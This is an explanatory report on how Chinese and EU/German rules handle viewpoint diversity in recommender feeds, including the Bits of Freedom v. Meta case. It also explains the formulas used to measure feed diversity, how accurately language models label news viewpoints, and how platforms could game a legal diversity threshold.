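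Viewpoint diversity is different, because the provisions don't require platforms to show both sides of a dispute. If the clip about the bridge praises it, Article 11 gives Douyin no reason to add a video by a villager who lost his house to the construction, and some reason to leave it out. The provisions already define the range of acceptable views, though whether a state should do so is a wider dispute.

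Wang and Zhang propose remedies of both kinds. They would put authoritative science sources on a white list and give their posts an initial boost in the ranking. They also suggest a "viewpoint balancer" that would recommend good material from other angles after someone reads an article taking one position on a social question involving science. This is a proposal for viewpoint diversity, but it covers only such questions, and platforms would decide what counts as good material.

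Officials' priorities for political content work against diversity. Zhuang wants to strengthen mainstream opinion online, and quotes President Xi Jinping's warning that the party cannot hold power in the long term unless it masters the internet. In *促进网络平台健康规范发展*, from the same issue of *Qiushi*, Yang (2026) complains that information cocoons still occur and that some platforms' algorithms are opaque. He also wants recommendation systems to combine positive energy, high quality and "large traffic". A platform manager who read both articles would have little doubt that promoting mainstream opinion comes before diversity.

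### Evidence on users and their beliefs

Chinese regulators care about what people think as well as what they see. According to CCTV, the problems that the CAC told platforms to address include worsening polarization of opinion. But the checklist items on cocoons concern features, techniques and the platforms' own summaries of results. A company could satisfy all of them without anyone finding out whether its users had become less extreme or had learned anything about people who disagree with them.

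Some research supports individual features. A team at Tsinghua University used large-scale data and models from statistical physics to study how cocoons form when people and recommenders respond to each other. The university's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* reports that negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, can help break the cycle. This supports the "not interested" button, provided people use it on subjects they see too often. Using it on unfamiliar subjects would presumably reinforce the cycle. The finding concerns the variety of content and doesn't establish that a more varied feed moderates anyone's views.

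We don't know whether China's rules have changed people's beliefs. One randomised trial could help show how information influences users' decisions to switch off personalised recommendations. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, registered a plan to recruit 1,200 Douyin users in three groups of 400. One group would first read that switching off personalisation helps prevent overuse and, a week later, that it broadens people's sources of information. A second group would read the same messages in reverse order, and a control group would read unrelated text.

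The main outcomes are whether people switch personalisation off, which they prove with screenshots, and how long they spend on Douyin. A secondary outcome is opinion polarisation, measured by survey. The researchers planned to finish in July 2025, with a further survey four weeks after the main ones. Their entry in the trial registry contains no results.

Even if the messages work, the trial might not show whether turning off personalisation changes people's beliefs, because it randomises the messages and not the switch. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points in how many people switch off. Suppose the messages lead 40 extra people in a group of 400 to turn personalisation off, and that this lowers those people's polarization by 0.3 standard deviations, a substantial effect. Averaged over the whole group, the difference is 0.1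 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations. The standard error of a comparison between two groups of 400 is about 0.07, more than twice as large, so the trial would probably miss the effect.

The researchers could reduce that error by using the answers people gave before they received the messages, but probably not by enough. A message about broader sources might also change how people answer the survey even if they don't change their settings. The trial tests the opt-out in Article 17, which may or may not give users a more varied feed. It can't measure how de-duplication, dispersal or Douyin's hundred targets affect the opinions of people who never open the settings menu.

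## What do EU rules require of recommender systems?

No EU rule sets how diverse a social media feed must be, although the EU does set a quota for video-on-demand services, whose catalogues must be at least 30% European works. For feeds, the EU relies mainly on the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, which Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) describe as the first supranational regulation on the transparency and controllability of recommender systems. The DSA requires platforms to explain how they rank items. The largest platforms must also look for harm that their systems do to society and, as in China, offer a feed without personalisation.

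### Explaining the feed and offering another

Article 27 applies to all online platforms except those run by small companies. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that scores posts the way X does would have to explain that it predicts likes, replies and shares, and why a share counts for more than a like. Article 27 doesn't require platforms to disclose the weights or what the ranking produces, so a platform could clearly explain a recommender that fills someone's feed with one side's videos.

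Article 38 also requires "very large" platforms to provide at least one non-profiling option for each of their recommender systems. A platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the European Commission has designated it as such.

Like Article 17 of China's provisions, Article 38 doesn't require the alternative feed to be varied. A platform could comply by showing the newest posts from accounts the user follows, or the most popular posts in the user's country. If the football fan who reads only outlets that back the government's pension plan follows those outlets and a few clubs, the first feed would show her football and the government's case. The second might include an argument against the plan, or might be mostly posts about pets.

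Platforms may also keep the personalised feed as the default, so it matters a great deal whether users can find the alternative. Under Article 27(3), a platform with several ranking options must let users select and change their preferred one at any time, through a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranked items appear. This rule always applies to very large platforms with a personalised feed, because Article 38 ensures that they have at least two options.

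### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Meta had built alternative feeds for Facebook and Instagram, but it had not made them easy to use. Instagram users had to tap the logo to find the chronological feed, and Facebook users had to go to a separate menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. Meta also returned people to the personalised feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section, so they had to opt out again each time. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, describes the result as "choice fatigue".

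Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court in a fast-track procedure shortly before the Dutch elections of 29 October 2025. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the non-profiling option directly and easily accessible for each type of content, including the homepage and short videos (reels). Meta also had to preserve users' choice when they moved around the app or reopened it (DLA Piper, *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice*, 2025). According to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, the court held that automatically switching users back was a "dark pattern". The DSA prohibits dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate people or get in the way of their choices.

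The court gave Meta two weeks to comply. Meta replied that it could not change its apps that quickly, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave it more time, according to EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025). Meta also appealed the ruling itself, but the appeal judges later upheld the orders and doubled the penalty for ignoring them, according to *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) by Bits of Freedom, which won the case.

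Bits of Freedom spent the following months testing the apps. Meta introduced the changes in phases, and two months after many users had received them, at least 4% still had the old interface. Meta also regularly shows different groups of users different versions of a screen to see which works best. When the testers saw an unexpected screen, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a decision to apply the court's orders to only some users.

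By August 2026, Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders. The organisation has an interest in presenting its case as a success, but it has little reason to judge Meta leniently, and it still disputes whether Meta made every change on time. Meta has taken the case to the highest Dutch court.

"Directly and easily accessible" doesn't specify a number of taps, but the judges could still decide that Meta's menus fell short because the rule is plainly meant to let people find the other feed and stay on it. The ruling protects the user's choice of feed, but whether a Dutch user who switches sees a wider range of views depends largely on whom she follows. Neither Article 27 nor Article 38 requires a platform to report how many people switch, so a platform can comply fully by offering an option that hardly anyone uses.

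### Assessing risks to pluralism

The DSA comes closest to a diversity duty in Article 34. At least once a year, very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" that their services create. These risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, among them "the freedom and pluralism of the media", and on "civic discourse and electoral processes". Platforms must consider how the design of their recommenders influences them. They must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

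To find a negative effect on pluralism, a platform has to compare its feed with something. Suppose its users see news from six outlets a week on average. If they would see four in a chronological feed, the platform can report that its recommender increases pluralism. If they saw nine before they started getting their news from the platform, a critic can report that it reduces pluralism. Article 34 doesn't specify which comparison to use. The number of outlets also doesn't measure how much their positions differ, since all six might support the pension plan.

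A platform could also read "pluralism of the media" as being about how it treats publishers. The main risk would then be that its moderators wrongly remove journalism, and the natural remedy would be a faster appeals process for newspapers. That concern is reasonable, but the remedy wouldn't change how the platform ranks content. A platform that wrote only about this risk would have trouble meeting its duty to consider recommender design, but adding a few paragraphs on ranking might be enough.

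Article 35 then requires measures against the risks a platform has found. These must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the listed examples include changing recommender systems and raising awareness. A platform that found a risk to pluralism could alter candidate generation so that news stories from more outlets reach the ranking stage. It could also run a campaign encouraging people to read widely, which would cost less and leave every feed unchanged. The Commission would have to say what effect it had expected before it could object that the campaign was ineffective.

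Under Article 37, platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is either of the last two, the platform has one month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

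The EU's use of independent auditors improves on China's 2024–25 checklist, which relied on companies to check themselves. Auditors can establish whether a platform assessed the risk, considered its recommender and kept the documents. But without an agreed measure of pluralism, they have little basis for declaring a feed too narrow. Articles 34, 35 and 37 don't require platforms to report a figure for diversity, and a platform that volunteers one can choose the formula.

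### The Commission and addictive design

The DSA's fines give platforms a much stronger reason to comply than those in China's 2022 provisions. NL Times' *“Addictive design”* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the "addictive" design of Facebook and Instagram violates the DSA. The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding items so that a feed never ends. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $12 billion, more than 800,000 times the highest fine in the Chinese provisions. Meta can contest the finding before the Commission makes a final decision.

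The DSA's articles on recommenders and systemic risk do not mention autoplay or infinite scroll. Article 34 lists serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being as a risk, but does not say which features cause it. The finding against Meta therefore suggests that the Commission can use a broadly worded law to demand specific design changes, and in principle it could try the same with pluralism.

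A case about pluralism would be harder to bring. Meta can switch off infinite scroll, and anyone with a phone can check that it has, but no single feature makes a feed one-sided. The Commission would have to describe a feed that was plural enough, which would mean deciding which views belong in the debate. Freedom of expression is also on Article 34's list, and Article 35 requires platforms to give particular consideration to how their measures affect fundamental rights. A platform told to promote certain opinions could cite both provisions in its defence.

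### Protecting news outlets

The *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) gives news organisations some protection against very large platforms. Under Article 18, an outlet can declare that it is editorially independent, answers to a regulator or a recognised press code, and doesn't publish AI-generated material without human review. A platform that accepts the declaration must normally give the outlet its reasons and 24 hours to reply before suspending the outlet's content, or making it less visible, for breaking the platform's terms.

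These safeguards have applied since August 2025 and don't prevent a platform from removing content, according to *European Media Freedom Act* by ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator. The Commission published guidelines on the declarations in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines on application of Article 18*. A platform owes a warning only when it acts because content conflicts with its terms. If a recommender ranks a newspaper's article three-hundredth because it predicts that few people will click, the newspaper has broken no terms, and Article 18 as worded gives it no right to a warning. Article 18 helps keep a varied supply of journalism on the platform but doesn't ensure that any particular reader sees it.

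Article 19 requires the European Board for Media Services, a body of national regulators, to organise regular discussions between platforms, media companies and civil society, partly to "foster access to diverse offerings of independent media" on very large platforms. The Board must report on the discussions to the Commission, but the article doesn't oblige platforms to change anything as a result. Article 20 gives people a right to customise the devices and interfaces through which they access television and radio programmes, such as the home screen of a smart television. The act also requires member states to ensure that public broadcasters provide "a plurality of information and opinions", but it has no such requirement for feeds.

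Germany has gone further than the EU in naming viewpoint diversity as a goal. Its sixteen states regulate media through a joint agreement, the Interstate Media Treaty. Two sections of the treaty begin by stating that they serve to secure diversity of opinion. Those sections apply to "media intermediaries", which include search engines, social networks and video-sharing platforms.

Section 93 of the treaty (Gesetze Bayern, *MStV*) requires intermediaries to disclose the central criteria by which they select and present content, and how those criteria are weighted. Article 27 of the DSA requires only the reasons for the weighting. A statute that took effect on 1 January 2025 specifies what counts as disclosure under the treaty. Users must be able to reach the information within two clicks and without logging in (Etteldorf, 2025, *Statute on the regulation of media intermediaries comes into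 force*). Intermediaries should also describe what their algorithms optimise for and whether payments affect the ranking.

Section 94 forbids intermediaries to discriminate against journalistic offerings whose visibility they influence especially strongly. The text on Gesetze Bayern lists two forms of discrimination. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria, without an objective reason, to favour or harm a particular offering. It also discriminates if the criteria themselves unfairly and systematically hinder certain offerings.

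A platform that has announced that it ranks news by predicted viewing time discriminates if it secretly halves the scores of a newspaper that has criticised it. But the treaty doesn't prescribe a mix of articles, so the platform has probably done nothing wrong if it applies the formula to everyone and a user's feed fills up with articles in favour of the pension plan. A rule that demoted every outlet with fewer than a million followers might count as the second kind of discrimination, since it would shut out small newspapers even if the platform applied it consistently.

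The first prohibition depends on what the platform has published, which gives platforms a reason to describe their criteria vaguely. A company that says it ranks by "relevance" can defend almost any decision as an application of its criteria. The 2025 statute makes this harder by requiring platforms to disclose their optimisation goals and the individual steps of the ranking process. Enforcement is also narrow. Under section 94, only the affected outlet can complain to the regulator, not a reader with a one-sided feed, though the regulator may act on its own initiative in obvious cases.

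### Paper compliance, or less to game?

Critics of the DSA's approach fear that platforms will respond to vague duties by writing long reports and leaving their feeds unchanged. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that the DSA's duties on recommenders needed a clearer standard, and that civil society and independent experts needed enough access to hold platforms to it. Meta's conduct in the Dutch case supports the worry. The duty to offer a non-profiling feed is among the most concrete in the DSA, yet Meta met it in a way that discouraged people from using that feed. A duty to consider pluralism leaves a company much more room for this kind of compliance, because the company defines the risk, chooses the remedy and reports on both.

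The case for leaving the duty vague is that a numerical target might be worse. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) point out that the range of perspectives people should see may depend on the political views and social groups in their country. An EU-wide figure would have to suit 27 countries with different parties and disputes. There is also no ready-made software for identifying viewpoints, and labelling articles by hand is slow and expensive. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek also found that the public datasets researchers use to develop news recommenders mostly help to predict clicks. If the EU demanded a diversity score next year, platforms would probably calculate it from the topic labels they already have.

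A platform could then reach the required score with cooking videos, and the Commission would have no ground for complaint. Under Article 35, the Commission could at least argue that cooking videos are not an "effective" measure against a risk to civic discourse. Germany's two-click limit can be gamed in a similar way, though the danger is smaller. The limit is easy to check, but a platform can place its explanation exactly two clicks away, behind the least inviting link on the page. The Dutch judges had only the words "directly and easily" to apply, so they could consider how the whole arrangement worked for users.

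The second argument is better on gaming, but it holds only if somebody enforces the vague duty and knows what it is for. Both conditions were met in Amsterdam, where a determined claimant relied on a provision with an obvious purpose. The pluralism duty lacks such a purpose because Articles 34 and 35 don't specify which model of democracy a feed should serve. A platform may therefore choose the model that requires the fewest changes, and the Commission would struggle to prove it wrong.

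The Commission could narrow the gap without a new law, because Article 35 lets it issue guidelines on particular risks. It could recommend that every very large platform calculate the same few measures of variety for its personalised feed and its non-profiling feed, and publish both sets of results. The Commission would first have to choose the formulas. Without a pass mark, platforms would have less to gain from inflating the figures, although some would still be tempted to do so to avoid bad headlines.

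## How is the diversity of a feed measured?

Before a formula can measure the diversity of a feed, someone has to sort the items into categories or decide how different any two of them are. That decision can matter more than the formula. Suppose two feeds have ten items each. Feed A is all politics, with five items from each of two opposing camps. Feed B has two items each on politics, cooking, sport, music and travel, and both political items come from the same camp.

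### Counting categories

The Gini–Simpson index is one of the simplest measures of diversity:

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σp²

Here p is the share of items in one category, and Σ adds up the squares of these shares across all categories. The index is the probability that two random picks from the feed fall into different categories, if the first item goes back before the second pick.

All of Feed A is about politics, so its topic score is 1 − 1² = 0. Feed B has five topics with a share of 0.2 each, so it scores 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.8. The political items in each feed can also be scored by camp. Feed A's are split evenly between two camps, so it scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Feed B's all come from one camp, so it scores 1 − 1² = 0. The same formula therefore rates Feed B as more diverse by topic and Feed A as more diverse by political camp.

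With n categories, the highest possible score is 1 − 1/n, so the maximum is 0.5 for two camps and 0.8 for five topics. If a law required a score of 0.6, a platform could easily meet it for the five topics but could not meet it for the two camps.

Shannon entropy uses the same shares:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Topic entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the category of a randomly chosen item is. Feed A's topic entropy is 0, because every item is about politics, and Feed B's is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Few people find bits intuitive. Van Dam (2019) explains in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* that entropy can be converted into an "effective number" of categories by raising 2 to the power of the entropy. Feed B has five effective topics. If six of its items were about cooking and one about each of the other subjects, it would still cover five topics but have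 only 3.4 effective ones.

### Measuring distances

Intra-list distance compares individual items instead of counting categories:

Intra-list distance = sum of the distances between all pairs of items ÷ number of pairs

Ten items form 45 pairs. If two items have a distance of 1 when their topics differ and 0 when they match, Feed B scores 40/45, or 0.89, and Feed A scores 0. With the same categories, all three formulas agree on which feed is more diverse:

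| Measure | Categories | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini–Simpson index | Topics | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gini–Simpson index | Camps, political items only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shannon entropy | Topics | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Shannon entropy | Camps, political items only | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Intra-list distance | Topics | 0 | 0.89 |
| Intra-list distance | Camps, political items only | 0.56 | 0 |

Researchers rarely use camps to measure diversity. According to the survey *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023), most papers define diversity by how much the recommended items resemble each other, based on either their categories or the lists of numbers that represent them in software. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) bases the distance between news articles on the words they contain. Four trained recommenders all scored between 0.98 and 0.99 out of 1 on this measure,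 because two articles seldom share many distinctive words. Two columns that oppose the same pension plan in different words would count as almost completely different.

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analyzing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, separates three properties that fields from ecology to energy policy combine when they speak of diversity. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. Twenty kinds of beetle are less diverse, in his example, than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. The Gini–Simpson index and entropy reflect variety and balance but ignore disparity. The Rao–Stirling measure adds it:

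Rao–Stirling diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

The shares of two different categories are pᵢ and pⱼ, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The sum counts each pair of categories twice, once in each order. If all the distances are 1, the result equals the Gini–Simpson index.

The choice of distances can decide which feed scores as more diverse. Suppose a regulator sets a distance of 1 between the two political camps, and also between politics and every other subject. It sets the distances between cooking, sport, music and travel at only 0.2, because they are all leisure. Feed A then scores 0.5 and Feed B 0.42. If the regulator had set the leisure subjects 0.5 apart, Feed B would have scored higher, at 0.56. The ranking changes when the leisure distance passes 0.375, and no fact about cooking and sport determines whether the distance should be above or below that number.

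Authors also calculate the score differently. Van Dam counts each pair of categories once, which halves every score. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, counts each pair twice, as above, but objects that a formula with two factors can't separate the three properties of variety, balance and disparity. He proposes measuring each separately and multiplying the results, and tries this on the patents of twenty cities. Boston and Rotterdam both scored 0.80 on Rao–Stirling, but 0.49 and 0.15 on his measure.

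However, his formula has a flaw. It measures balance with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everything is evenly spread. Feed B's topics are perfectly balanced, so the published formula would give it a diversity score of 0. A regulator that copied a formula like this into a rule without testing it on simple cases would reward the opposite of what it wanted.

Van Dam identifies a limit of any measure built on pairs. His example concerns industries and occupations, but it also applies to news. Suppose three articles about pensions each quote three people. In one set, all three articles quote the same minister and otherwise quote different people, so seven people are quoted in total. In another set, each pair of articles has a different person in common, so six people are quoted. In both sets, any two articles have exactly one person in common, so Rao–Stirling gives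 both sets the same score.

Catalogue coverage measures the whole service instead of one feed:

Catalogue coverage = items recommended to at least one user ÷ items available

As with Spotify's podcasts, the figure can be high even when each person's feed is narrow. A service with 1,000 articles could reach 100% by giving each of 100 readers ten articles on a single subject, as long as no two readers got the same article.

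### Comparing a feed with a reference

These formulas all treat more variety as better. *Recommenders with a mission*, by Vrijenhoek and colleagues, instead proposes five measures that compare a feed with a reference, such as the user's reading history. Whether the two should be similar or different depends on the model of democracy the feed is meant to serve.

| Measure | What it looks at in the feed | What it compares the feed with |
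|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics, or how difficult the articles are | The user's reading history |
| Fragmentation | News events | Other users' feeds |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in the articles | All available articles |
| Representation | Viewpoints | All available articles |
| Alternative voices | People from minority and majority groups | All available articles |

The original versions used different formulas and scales. Calibration had no upper limit, while activation ran from −1 to 1. The paper's formula for the alternative voices ratio gives a value above 1 when minority groups get more than their share of mentions, but the accompanying text says the reverse.

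The first version of *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt all five measures on a single two-step method. Readers are less likely to see items further down a list, so *RADio* first gives each item a weight of 1 divided by its rank. The second item counts half as much as the first, and the tenth counts a tenth as much. A category's share is then the total weight of its items divided by the total weight of all items.

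Suppose Feed A lists all five items from one camp before any from the other. The camp on top has half the items but 78% of the weight (2.28/2.93). A gentler set of weights, common in search engine research, would give it 65%. The researchers chose the steeper weights because people look at only a small fraction of the available news.

RADio then calculates how far the weighted feed, Q, diverges from the reference, P. Its preferred formula is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

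D = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q))

H is Shannon entropy, and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. If half of the available political articles come from each camp, the reordered Feed A's divergence from them is about 0.25 with rank weights and 0 without.

A divergence score measures how much a feed differs from the available articles, but not in which direction. Suppose a fifth of the people mentioned in the available articles belong to minority groups. A feed that mentions no one from those groups has a divergence of 0.33, and so does a feed in which they make up 57% of the people mentioned. Anyone who wants more minority voices therefore has to check the minority share as well as the score.

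The researchers tested RADio on data from Microsoft News, using software to estimate most of what they needed. They measured emotion with a standard sentiment tool and representation by looking for mentions of politicians and parties. For alternative voices, they counted a person as a minority voice if the software couldn't match the name to a Wikipedia page. This test would count a retired bank manager with no Wikipedia page as a minority voice, but not a famous politician from an ethnic minority. The researchers call this approach "largely oversimplified".

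Such scores need a baseline. For example, a random selection of articles scored 0.26 on representation, about twice as high as the trained recommenders, although random selections should reflect the available articles on average. Chance probably explains part of the difference. If someone draws two political articles at random from an evenly divided supply, both will come from the same camp half the time. A regulator who saw only the 0.26 might mistake the effect of chance in short lists for bias.

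RADio's creators intend it to help developers evaluate their systems, "not to serve as thresholds or strict guidelines." They later released a simplified version of the software, *RADio-* (2024), because the original code was slow and hard to reuse.

### Choosing categories and references

Each of these measures depends on decisions that its formula doesn't specify. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues switched from broad categories such as "sports" to finer ones such as American football and baseball, the average calibration score rose from about 0.6 to 0.8. The same recommendations now seemed to match readers' interests less well.

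Researchers often use whatever categories the available data provide. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek found that 98 of the 171 recent technical papers that built and tested a news recommender used the Microsoft data, which label all political news "politics". Those labels can't distinguish a preference for Democrats from one for Republicans. None of the four main public datasets they examined has ready-made viewpoint labels.

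RADio's divergence also treats all categories as equally different. Replacing one left-wing party with another changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party would, if the shares are the same. Rao–Stirling can reflect the difference only if somebody supplies the distances between categories.

The choice of reference matters just as much. In the pension example, the feed with six articles for the plan, four against it and two about manual workers has the same proportions as the day's articles. Without rank weights, its divergence is 0 from the day's articles, 0.18 from an equal split, and 0.35 from the reversed shares. A law requiring "low divergence" would therefore have to name the reference.

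Comparing a feed with the available articles also hides any bias in those articles. If a news site publishes nothing against the pension plan, a feed with nothing against it gets a perfect score of 0 on representation. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing the feed with an outside reference instead, such as other publishers' output or the parties' shares in government. On older measures, too, the highest score isn't necessarily the best. *D-RDW* (2025), which compares recommenders on Danish news, ranks them by how close their scores are to those that its chosen mix of articles would produce.

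Researchers can use the same name for different measures. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applies RADio without rank weights and replaces viewpoints with frames, the angles from which articles tell a story. Its "alternative voices" score measures how much the frames differ from those in the user's history, and doesn't take minority groups into account. Two platforms could therefore both report an alternative voices score of 0.4 but have measured unrelated things.

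Whoever measures diversity must also choose between measuring what the recommender shows and what people click. In the data that *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examines, the largest category made up 37% of recommended articles but 69% of clicked ones. Part of that gap arose because most people click on very few articles, and a person with two clicks can't have a varied record. The gap shrank to about 7 percentage points among users with enough data, when their clicks were matched to what each of them was shown.

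### How accurate are viewpoint labels?

Software that assigns viewpoint labels still makes many mistakes. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models label 12,000 political news articles, divided equally among those three categories. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate at 48%, followed by GPT-5 at 47.5%, and the least accurate model was right 33.5% of the time.

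The reference labels come from AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias. Kennedy and colleagues treat them as a practical reference, not as the truth, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Newer models may also do better. But all the commercial models labelled too many articles "center", and apart from DeepSeek they largely agreed with each other, so an auditor who checked one model's labels against another's could easily miss this error.

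Such errors can make a one-sided feed seem varied. Suppose a model mislabels 60% of left-wing and right-wing articles as centrist and labels the rest correctly. A feed of ten left-wing articles then appears to have six centrist and four left-wing ones, so its viewpoint Gini–Simpson score is 0.48 instead of 0. A feed with five articles from each side scores 0.56 instead of 0.5. The errors therefore shrink the gap between the two feeds' scores from 0.5 to 0.08.

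*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It compares models' partisanship scores for 250 television news segments with people's average scores. Scores from three commercial models accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in the human scores, and scores from two open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for about 75%.

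The difference in tasks may explain much of the contrast. A score on a scale can be nearly right, whereas a choice between three labels is right or wrong, and averaging several people's scores smooths out their disagreements. Television partisanship may also be easier to recognise. The results suggest that models could help compare thousands of feeds if people have checked a sample for a consistent lean. Models are much less suitable for deciding whether two political items in one user's feed come from the same camp.

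Left and right are also crude categories, and could miss a position such as the proposal for manual workers even if every label were correct. Frames are more detailed labels, such as "economic" or "morality", but software often gets them wrong too. In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) used a classifier that was right 67% of the time on American-based test data and 53% on Portuguese-language news. It did especially badly on abstract frames such as morality and fairness.

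In one study, a recommender gave users up to 50% more exposure to frames they hadn't clicked on before. The study used the same classifier's labels to choose the articles and to measure the result, so the true increase could be different.

Software has to identify which articles are political before it can label their viewpoints. *Beyond the Link* (2025) compares several language models with human coders on this simpler task. The models' labels often matched the coders' labels, but Llama labelled noticeably more articles as political. If a platform used Llama to select the articles for a viewpoint score, the score would cover articles that most people wouldn't consider political.

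### Do users notice?

A diversity score can be accurate and still not match what people see as diverse. Vrijenhoek and colleagues, in their interview study of Dutch media organisations, describe an experiment by Jesse and colleagues that compared people's impressions with intra-list similarity, the reverse of intra-list distance. Intra-list similarity could be a good proxy for what people perceived, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The researchers concluded that each version needs testing with users in the field where it will apply; a version that works for recipes might fail for news.

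This kind of test would have shown that the intra-list scores of 0.98 and 0.99 were misleading, because readers would surely see some similarity between two columns against the same pension plan. It is less useful for checking whether a feed includes the main viewpoints. Most people would probably call Feed B more varied than Feed A, and they would be right about the topics. But a reader who has never heard the case for letting builders retire early won't notice that it is missing.

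## How can a diversity score rise while what people take in stays the same?

Suppose a regulator settles on a formula anyway and sets a legal minimum. Every platform then has a new problem to solve:

maximize E(feed), subject to D(feed) ≥ d

E is the engagement the platform predicts, D is the feed's diversity score and d is the minimum. Many different feeds will meet the minimum, and the platform can legally show any of them. Some are more profitable than others, so it shows users the one with the highest predicted engagement.

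### The cheapest feed that passes

Suppose a user's ten-slot feed contains only political videos from one camp. The platform predicts 0.20 likes for each of those videos, 0.17 for a cooking video and 0.04 for a political video from the other camp. The regulator counts the two camps as separate categories and requires a Gini–Simpson score of at least 0.4.

Meeting the requirement takes at least three replacements. If all three come from one other category, the score is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42. Three cooking videos reduce the predicted likes from 2.00 to 1.91 (4.5%), while three videos from the other camp reduce them to 1.52 (24%). The software therefore picks cooking, and it stops at three because a fourth would reduce predicted likes further with no legal benefit.

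This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or even knowing about it. Logé (2025), in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, proposes an algorithm to protect users from filter bubbles, and it works in much the same way. The algorithm replaces the item most similar to the rest of the list with the most different item whose predicted rating is at least as high as the lowest already on the list. If no such item helps, the algorithm relaxes the rating requirement a little and tries again, until the list reaches the diversity threshold. The aim is to give every user some variety while losing as little relevance as possible, but a platform that cared only about passing an inspection could use the same algorithm.

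Companies have good reason to care about the difference between 4.5% and 24%. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that Netflix would lose 16% of its engagement if it recommended titles at random, and 12% if it recommended whatever was popular. It would lose 4% even if it went back to matrix factorization, an older method of personalisation.

### Four ways for a score to fail

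Manheim and Garrabrant also start from a regulator who sets a threshold on a metric. Their four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, but each has a different cause.

Measurement error alone produces the regressional variant. Suppose a platform tests twenty versions of its recommender and keeps the one with the highest viewpoint score. That version is probably more diverse than average, but its score probably also benefited from some mislabelled articles. If true diversity and labelling error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a version that scores 2 points above average is actually about 1 point above it. Every imperfect metric has this problem, but it is the least worrying of the four variants because the regulator still gets half of the apparent improvement in this example.

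In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary feeds fails for unusual ones. Among unadjusted feeds, those with more topics may well contain more opinions. But if a platform raises the topic score of a ten-item feed to its maximum, every item covers a different subject, so the feed can't contain two views on any one subject.

A regulator can also mistake a symptom for a cause, which leads to the causal variant. Suppose a survey finds that people with varied feeds understand their opponents better. The explanation might be that curious people look up opposing arguments and learn from them, which also trains the recommender to vary their feeds. If the regulator then orders varied feeds for everyone, incurious people's feeds will score higher for diversity, but those people won't become curious. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades,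 which doesn't improve their learning.

In the adversarial variant, people manipulate the measure to serve their own aims. The standard example, which may be a legend, is that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Platforms can similarly raise a diversity score by splitting categories. Suppose all ten videos in a feed are about football, and the platform splits that label into highlights, transfers, interviews, tactics and fan videos. With two videos under each new label, the Gini–Simpson score rises from 0 to 0.8, although the videos are the same. The short-video platform that Li and colleagues described already labels its videos at three levels of detail, so it would only need to report a finer level. It is hard to prove that a platform split its labels to raise the score, because finer labels often have legitimate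 uses. If a rule counted outlets, publishers could do something similar by splitting one website into five.

### How badly can a score mislead?

Some of these failures waste effort, while others make things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look for the difference in the errors. They write the measure as the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

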